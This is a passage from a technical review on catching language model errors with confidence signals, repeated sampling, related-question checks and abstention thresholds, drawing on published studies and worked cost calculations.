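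The token probability result is more informative, because Tan and colleagues did not select on it directly. Token probability still does only slightly better than guessing. The sampling formula would predict this weak result, since an error that comes back every time usually has a high probability. The slight advantage over guessing is perhaps because temperature 0.5 makes models look more settled than they are. An answer with probability 0.8 and one rival comes back in all 15 repeats 40% of the time at temperature 0.5, but only about 4% of the time at temperature 1. A builder who measures agreement at a low temperature will therefore count some errors as confident even though the token probability could have caught them.

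P(True) and the probes did better, so repeated errors are partly detectable. The model's judgment of a finished answer and its internal state contain some information that its choice of answer doesn't. P(True) averaged 0.66 and required one short call. Beating P(True) on this kind of error would be a harder test for a related-question check than beating semantic entropy.

A second model may also help, because models often make different self-consistent errors. Of the 4,638 self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 70B repeated 5.4% and Qwen2.5-14B repeated 13.6%. On SciQ, Llama repeated 15.9% and Qwen2.5-14B repeated 28.7%. The overlap may be larger among recent models on hard questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of Ding's science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance.

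### What this implies for related questions

DECK and the study of self-consistent errors both repeat the original question, so neither shows that related questions would fail to catch the error. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, a model answered every time that aluminium is the lightest widely used structural metal, when the answer is magnesium. Many web pages make the same mistake, and a reworded question would probably get the same reply. But a model asked for the densities of aluminium and magnesium may well give the right figures (about 2.7 and 1.7 grams per cubic centimetre), which contradict its answer. Related questions are less likely to expose an invented answer to an unanswerable question, because that answer may not imply anything the model would contradict.

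The most direct evidence on current models comes from *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026). It used 200 questions from each of four financial datasets, three of them professional exams and one of calculations from company tables. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question and then up to ten kinds of variant, including paraphrases, translations, reordered options, irrelevant additions and negations, with three variants of each kind. Scoring each kind separately gave 23,170 pairs of a question and a kind of variant.

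| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.8 or more) | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Answers with low consistency had about eight times the odds of error of those with high consistency. Yet 60% of the errors had high consistency, because so many of the answers did. Accepting only consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% and keep 90% of the answers. A stricter threshold would hardly help, since most of the high-consistency errors had perfect or near-perfect consistency.

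This is good evidence that related questions of these kinds miss most errors. It doesn't show whether they catch errors that confidence misses, because Zhang and colleagues recorded no confidence signal. Confidence might also have flagged the 801 inconsistent errors, and some of the 1,213 consistent ones might have had low confidence.

The scoring may also have hidden some useful conflicts. It counts a model as consistent when it gives the same answer to every variant, but a negated question has a different correct answer. A model that picks the same option for "which of these is a liability?" and "which of these is not a liability?" is therefore counted as consistent even though it has contradicted itself. Among the consistent errors under negation, the model gave an identical answer to every variant 86% of the time. A check for contradictions between the answers would have flagged those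 errors. Since the ten kinds of variant were scored separately, a model that repeated an error across three paraphrases may also have changed its answer on another kind. Most of the variants changed only wording or format, and none asked for the parts or consequences of an answer.

#### Consistent models with more clinical mistakes

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* reports twelve tests of ten models, each using linked prompts. A model writes something that should meet a criterion, then judges or uses it in a separate call. For instance, it edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then tries to answer the edited question. For each of a set of medical concepts, the paper compares consistency with how often the model reproduced mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This comparison does not show that consistency predicts error within a model, though it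 is easy to misread that way.

More consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. The regression coefficient was 1.116 (p = 0.036, allowing for correlation between results from the same model). When the regression included a separate term for each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). Within a model, higher consistency on a concept did not predict more or fewer mistakes on it.

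Whether consistency checks can screen one model's answers depends on the within-model result, which was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. That result also compares whole concepts, such as triage, using test questions separate from the mistakes, so it doesn't test whether a conflict with one answer signals that the answer is wrong. The between-model result is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency, though it rests on ten models. A model that tends to approve whatever it is shown could look consistent and also overlook omissions. This would fit the finding that the between-model link was much weaker without the test in which models judged answers supported by incomplete reasoning.

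#### Differences that repeats cannot show

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Illusions of Confidence?* that related questions can distinguish between answers that look identical when the same question is repeated. They started with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When the prompt contained misleading material, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For each question, they then asked the model roughly eight others on related facts and measured how often it answered correctly.

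Among questions with perfect agreement, those with strong neighboring knowledge lost less accuracy under interference. In one test with misleading speakers, accuracy fell 17.6 points for the 35% of questions with the highest neighbor scores and 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed similar gaps. The neighbor score therefore measured something that 30 repeats did not. But Xu and colleagues tested how well knowledge resists interference, and all the original answers were right, so whether the score can separate right answers from wrong ones remains untested. The score also requires the correct answers to the neighboring questions, which a deployed screen doesn't have.

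### Recognizing each condition in one's own data

A builder with token probabilities can test whether repeats add anything to them without grading any answers. If repeats only estimate the token probability, then among answers with a token probability near 0.8, agreement over ten repeats should average about 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.13. If the observed values fit this pattern, and groups at other probabilities fit theirs, the repeats are redundant. If the standard deviation is 0.30 instead, something else is varying, such as the chain of reasoning. The same test works for rewordings, but extra variation there may come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning. Only graded answers can show whether the extra variation helps detect errors.

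With graded answers, the two conditions look different.

| What to examine | Consistency repeats confidence | Both signals miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with nearly equal confidence | Consistent and inconsistent ones are right equally often | Many wrong answers are as consistent as the right ones |
| Where the errors are | Mostly where confidence is already low | Among confident, fully consistent answers |
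| Risk as both thresholds tighten | Falls about as far as with confidence alone | Stops falling well above zero |
| Adding more repeats | Agreement moves closer to the token probability | The same errors remain |

Both conditions can hold in the same data, since consistency may repeat confidence everywhere and both may still miss a group of errors.

The most useful measure of how often confidence and consistency both miss errors is the error rate among answers with top confidence and full agreement. If that rate exceeds the tolerable risk, stricter thresholds on these two signals can't solve the problem. Measuring it takes a fairly large sample, because the true rate could be as high as 1% even if 300 such answers contain no errors.

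A person should then read the errors in that group, starting with the reference answers. A wrong reference answer can make a correct answer look like a confident, repeated error, and Ding found that a few of the persistent errors in his study were on questions that appeared ambiguous or mislabeled. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, 83% of the errors on the company-table calculations were consistent, compared with 48% on the easiest exam. Such a high share is a reason to check for faulty labels or rounding differences before attributing the errors to the model. The genuine errors may have something in common, such as questions with no answer, popular misconceptions or a document that the model misreads the same way every time.

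This is also the right group for trying related questions. Suppose a check on the 237 answers in the first row of the Llama-3-8B table flagged 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Removing the flagged answers would eliminate 14 errors and about 20 right answers, and the error rate would fall from 14.8% to about 10.3%.

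## Deciding where extra queries are worth paying for

At the rates assumed for those 237 trusted answers, a related-question check would remove 14 errors and reject about 20 correct answers. At five questions per answer, it would take 1,185 queries, or about 85 for each error removed. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and whether the same queries would do more good on other answers.

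### Counting the calls

The table counts the extra calls per answer for k repeats or k related questions.

| Signal | Extra calls | With k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | none | 0 |
| Stated confidence, asked separately | one | 1 |
| P(True) | one | 1 |
| Sample agreement on labels or numbers | k | 5 |
| Semantic entropy on free text | k, plus k(k − 1) checks by a small inference model | 5 + 20 |
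| Related questions written by hand, with yes-or-no replies | k | 5 |
| Related questions written by a model | 1 + 3k | 16 |

The last row extends the earlier count of ten calls for three questions. These calls differ in price because comparing two short replies takes a few tokens, while a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. A builder should therefore convert the counts into tokens before comparing signals. Repeated queries can run at the same time, so together they add roughly the delay of one answer, but the writing, filtering, answering and comparing steps must run in sequence.

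### The price of a caught error

Consider a band of answers with similar confidence, and suppose the system rejects any that fail the check. Let e be the band's error rate, d the share of its wrong answers that fail, f the share of its right answers that fail, and k the queries per answer. Then

- queries per error caught = k / (e × d)
- right answers lost per error caught = (1 − e) × f / (e × d)

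If a query costs c and a right answer is worth V, catching one error costs (kc + (1 − e)fV) / (e × d), where k is the number of queries per answer, e is the error rate, and d and f are the shares of wrong and right answers that fail the check. Among the 700 high-confidence answers in the earlier 1,000-answer example, 40 of the 70 wrong answers and 60 of the 630 right ones fail the informative check. With five queries per answer, catching one error takes an average of 87.5 queries and loses 1.5 right answers.

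As the model improves, a check uses more queries and rejects more right answers for every error it catches. Suppose only 1% of the answers in a confidence band are wrong, and a check that uses five extra queries per answer flags half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Rejecting every flagged answer would then take 1,000 queries and discard about ten right answers for each error caught. Cheaper queries would lower the cost of catching an error, but not the number of right answers rejected. In such a band, it makes more sense to send flagged answers to a person or a stronger model than to reject them.

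Catching the next error can also cost far more than the average. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, tested a small vision-language model on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable multiple-choice questions about images. A probe read the model's scores for its first token and replaced suspect answers with "none of the above". The last three rows differ only in the probe's threshold.

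| Threshold | Unanswerable questions caught | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 54.6% | – |
| Loses no right answers in the calibration data | 61.9% | 0 |
| Loses at most 0.5% in the calibration data | 74.1% | 8 |
| The probe's default | 92.2% | 298 |

Moving from the second row to the third catches about 612 more unanswerable questions, or 76 for each right answer lost. Going from there to the default catches about 915 more, but only three for each right answer lost. A builder who looked only at the default's overall record would see about six caught per right answer lost and miss how few right answers the first part lost.

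### Which answers to check

Suppose the informative check uses five handwritten questions per answer, each requiring one call. When the system skips the check, it accepts high-confidence answers and abstains on low-confidence ones.

| Answers checked | Queries | Answers given | Right / wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 700 | 630 / 70 | 90% |
| All | 5,000 | 750 | 690 / 60 | 92% |
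| Low confidence only | 1,500 | 850 | 750 / 100 | 88.2% |
| High confidence only | 3,500 | 600 | 570 / 30 | 95% |

Checking the low-confidence answers recovers 120 right answers that the system would have withheld, at 12.5 queries each, but also lets in 30 wrong ones. This increases coverage and slightly lowers accuracy. Checking the high-confidence answers reduces coverage and raises accuracy.

Whether extra queries are worth paying for depends on R, the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one. Before counting the price of queries, checking low-confidence answers is worthwhile if R is below 4, because it adds 120 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Checking high-confidence answers is worthwhile if R is above 1.5, because it removes 40 wrong answers but loses 60 right ones. A trivia app with an R of 1 should therefore check only the low band, and a service with an R of 10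 only the high band. Between 1.5 and 4, checking everything is best, but if each query costs 1% of the value of a right answer, that range shrinks to between about 2.4 and 3.5. A system with an R below 0.5 should answer everything without checking, and one with an R above 19 should answer nothing.

A fixed limit on risk can lead to a different choice. If at most 10% of the answers may be wrong, checking only the low band breaks the limit, with 11.8% wrong, while checking everything meets it, with 8% wrong. Checking the whole low band and a random half of the high band just meets the limit, with 80 of 800 answers wrong. It uses 3,250 queries, 1,750 fewer than checking everything, and gives 50 more answers. Checking the less confident half of the high band would probably do better still.

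### A second look before abstaining

Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, built ReCoVERR, a system that asks related questions only when confidence is low. A vision-language model answers a question about an image, and the system returns the answer if the model's confidence clears a threshold. Otherwise, an object detector and a captioning model describe the image, and GPT-3.5 writes ten short questions that bear on the answer. The vision-language model answers them, and the system keeps only the replies that are reliable and relevant. A reply is reliable if its confidence is at least one minus the tolerated risk, so 80% if the tolerance is 20%. It is relevant if replacing it with its opposite changes the probability that the original answer follows by at least 0.2.

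The system returns the original answer if the kept replies together imply it with a probability of at least 0.9. Otherwise it asks ten more questions, and it abstains if the replies still fall short after ten rounds. In one example, the model said with a confidence of 0.53 that a bus had the colors of the British flag. When asked for the color of the bus, it answered "yellow and blue" with a confidence of 0.93, and the system abstained. Checking one doubtful answer can take 100 questions, plus the calls that rephrase and weigh each reply.

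The table gives coverage, then actual risk, for 1,075 questions that need outside knowledge (A-OKVQA). The last column is the error rate among answers that the full system gave but the confidence threshold alone would have withheld. The paper doesn't report this rate, but it follows from the paper's figures.

| Tolerated risk | Model | Confidence alone | With image tools | With tools and related questions | Wrong among added answers |
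|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | BLIP2 | 3.4% / 4.1% | 23.4% / 13.2% | 23.6% / 14.0% | 16% |
| 10% | InstructBLIP | 26.4% / 8.5% | 34.1% / 10.4% | 38.7% / 11.8% | 19% |
| 10% | LLaVA-1.5 | 25.1% / 8.2% | 30.0% / 9.6% | 45.4% / 11.3% | 15% |
| 20% | BLIP2 | 21.9% / 11.9% | 33.6% / 15.1% | 36.7% / 16.1% | 22% |
| 20% | InstructBLIP | 56.6% / 17.5% | 59.7% / 17.8% | 65.0% / 18.6% | 26% |
| 20% | LLaVA-1.5 | 59.3% / 16.5% | 61.8% / 17.3% | 72.7% / 19.5% | 33% |

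At a 20% tolerance, coverage rose by 8 to 15 points and risk stayed within the limit. At 10%, coverage rose by 12 to 20 points, but risk exceeded the limit for all three models. Related questions accounted for 15 of LLaVA's 20 extra points at the 10% tolerance, but almost none of BLIP2's gain, which came from the image tools instead.

The gains also came with higher risk. Srinivasan and colleagues designed the evidence test to keep the error rate of the added answers within the tolerance, but that rate exceeded the tolerance in all six rows. Overall risk stayed below 20% only because the confidence threshold had left some slack. A looser threshold could have used the same slack without asking any questions, but the study doesn't include that baseline. Even so, LLaVA's extra answers at the 20% tolerance were right about twice as often as they were wrong, so they are worth having if R is below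 2.

Replies to related questions helped only when the model was confident in them. When Srinivasan and colleagues lowered the confidence required of these replies from 80% to 50%, risk rose from 16.1% to 28.4% for BLIP2 and from 18.6% to 25.9% for InstructBLIP. Their method also doesn't check answers the model is already confident in, so it can't catch errors that the model repeats with confidence.

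### Keeping to the risk target

A later paper, *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains why ReCoVERR overshot. It tested 3,000 claims that some object appears in a picture, scoring each claim by how much the probability LLaVA-1.5 assigns to it drops when a black image replaces the picture. For doubtful claims, the system also scores five zoomed-in crops and keeps the highest score. Keeping the old threshold after adding the crops exceeded the risk target on all 300 random splits of the data, and a rule modeled on ReCoVERR's exceeded it on about half.

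Extra crops can only raise a claim's score, so false claims clear the old threshold too. Xu and colleagues therefore run the whole procedure, crops included, on the calibration claims and choose the threshold from the resulting scores. The table gives the coverage they could guarantee at each risk target.

| Risk target | No extra look | Crops for every claim | Crops for borderline claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
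| 5% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 41% | 42% |

At the 10% target, checking only the borderline claims gave more coverage than checking every claim, and it took about two extra passes per claim instead of five. Checking every claim did worse because crops for clearly false claims mostly produced misleadingly high scores. At 5%, the extra passes lowered the guaranteed coverage. Part of that loss came from searching over more settings, which requires a stricter test for each one.

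Checking crops of a picture is more like repeating a question than asking a related one, but the study also tests a check based on logic. Mirroring a picture makes a true claim that one object is left of another false. Measuring how the claim's probability changed under mirroring raised AUROC from 0.574 to 0.765 for these claims. Flipping pictures upside down to check "above" and "below" claims did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), because the model's judgments of upside-down pictures were uninformative.

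These guarantees rest on an upper confidence bound for the error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the same approach for text questions. It chooses the loosest threshold whose upper bound, rather than observed error rate, is within the target. In the 1,000-answer example, checking the high band left 600 accepted answers with 30 errors, an observed rate of 5%. The 95% upper bound is about 6.7%, so a builder couldn't promise 5%. To make that promise, the builder would need no more than about 20 errors in 600 accepted answers.

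### Getting more from fewer queries

When each sample is a full chain of reasoning, the second sample usually adds the most for the compute it takes. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, comparing stated confidence, agreement among samples, and the plain average of the two. The table gives AUROC.

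| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 | Agreement, 8 | Both, 2 | Both, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Using both signals with two samples worked better than using either one with eight. In mathematics, the second sample added 0.129 and the next six together added 0.042. The scores apply to the most common answer among the samples, so a builder screening a fixed answer may see smaller gains. The comparison also leaves out token probability.

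Semantic entropy makes poor use of small samples because it depends only on the share of replies with each meaning. Two replies with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and so do ten, although ten are much stronger evidence that the model answers consistently. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) instead uses a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief about how the model's replies are spread over the possible meanings and updates it with each sample. With two possible meanings and a uniform prior, two matching replies give an expected entropy of 0.46 and ten give 0.25.

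The method also uses the probability of each sampled reply, since a meaning must be at least as probable as the replies that express it. If one reply has a probability near 1, the entropy must be near zero. The system can stop sampling once its estimate is precise enough, which saves queries on easy questions.

Across three open models and four question sets, estimating semantic entropy from two samples gave an average AUROC of 0.749 with the Bayesian method and 0.677 with counting. With five samples, the averages were 0.781 and 0.765. Switching from counting with five samples to the Bayesian method with two saves three calls and lowers AUROC by 0.016. Overall, the Bayesian method needed 59% as many samples to match ordinary semantic entropy. But it requires token probabilities, which may be enough on their own where they are available. For Mistral Small, the largest of the three models,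 the likelihood of one answer gave a higher AUROC on reading comprehension than the Bayesian method with two samples (0.698 against 0.667).

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid repeated sampling when the model is in use. They draw ten samples for each training question, compute semantic entropy, and train a linear classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the entropy will be high or low. Training needs no graded answers. The classifier can work from the state before the model writes anything, so a system could abstain without generating an answer.

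On new kinds of questions, the probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of similar probes trained on graded answers. On familiar kinds, the two were about equal. The sampling methods still performed better than the probes, but they used about ten times as much compute. Like semantic entropy, the probes can't flag errors that the model repeats every time.

Cheap signals can also decide which answers get the expensive ones. *The Alignment Tax* gives the cost of such a sequence. The paper (2026) has each stage pass on only the answers it can't settle, so if the stages cost c₁, c₂ and c₃ and the first two pass on shares β₁ and β₂, the average cost is

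c₁ + β₁c₂ + β₁β₂c₃.

Suppose token probability settles 60% of answers with no extra calls, P(True) settles half of the rest with one call each, and the remaining 20% get the 16-call related-question check. The average is 0.4 + 3.2 = 3.6 calls per answer, compared with 17 for running everything. But the sequence can miss more errors, because a confident error accepted at the first stage never reaches the later check that might have caught it.

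The first stage may not need the whole of a long answer. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) track the raw token scores as the model writes and stop when the strongest ones no longer change. They found that part of an answer was often enough to estimate its uncertainty.

### Running a pilot

The pilot should use questions like those the system will receive, with graded answers. By the earlier estimate, about 1,700 answers are enough if the check catches half of the errors that confidence misses. The builder should run every signal on every answer, including the confident ones. This takes about 27,000 calls if a model writes the questions. The builder can then simulate any policy from the records without more queries.

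The builder first uses the data to run the earlier test of whether extra queries add value at the tolerable risk. The result may not carry over to another task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared one P(True) call with a score that needs no extra query, the probability of the chosen option's text relative to the other options. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the call raised coverage at 10% risk from 33% to 46%, but at 20% risk it made almost no difference (67% against 68%). On questions about common misconceptions, the call reduced coverage at 10% risk from 12% to almost nothing. The two signals sometimes scored different answers, so the differences are approximate, but they are large enough to change whether the extra call is worth making.

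If related questions add nothing to the best confidence baseline with the same number of repeats, the builder can drop them. If they do help, it is also worth testing how to divide the queries among the different kinds, since DINCO did worse when all its queries were of one kind.

Next, the builder chooses which answers to check. *UCCI* (2026), a method for deciding when a small model should hand over to a larger one, uses graded answers to convert token-level uncertainty into an error probability, then picks the threshold with the lowest cost on held-out data. The builder uses the same conversion to get the error probability e for each confidence band, and takes d and f from the pilot. Checking a high-confidence band is worthwhile if e × d × R is greater than (1 − e) × f plus the cost of k queries, measured in right answers. Checking a band where the system would otherwise abstain is worthwhile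 if the number of right answers recovered is greater than R times the number of wrong answers let in, plus the cost of the queries. Once the bands are fixed, the builder runs the finished procedure on fresh graded answers and sets the final threshold from those results, using the upper bound.

The system needs a new test whenever the model, the reasoning setting, the prompts or the mix of questions changes. When Srinivasan and colleagues moved ReCoVERR to another set of image questions without retuning it, BLIP2's risk was 25.7%, above the 20% tolerance they had set. In Phalod's tests, rewording the verification prompt lowered one small model's AUROC on the misconception questions from 0.620 to 0.548. Between tests, the system can keep running the full check on a small random sample of all its answers, including those in bands it normally doesn't check. If the share that passes shifts, a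 new batch should be graded.
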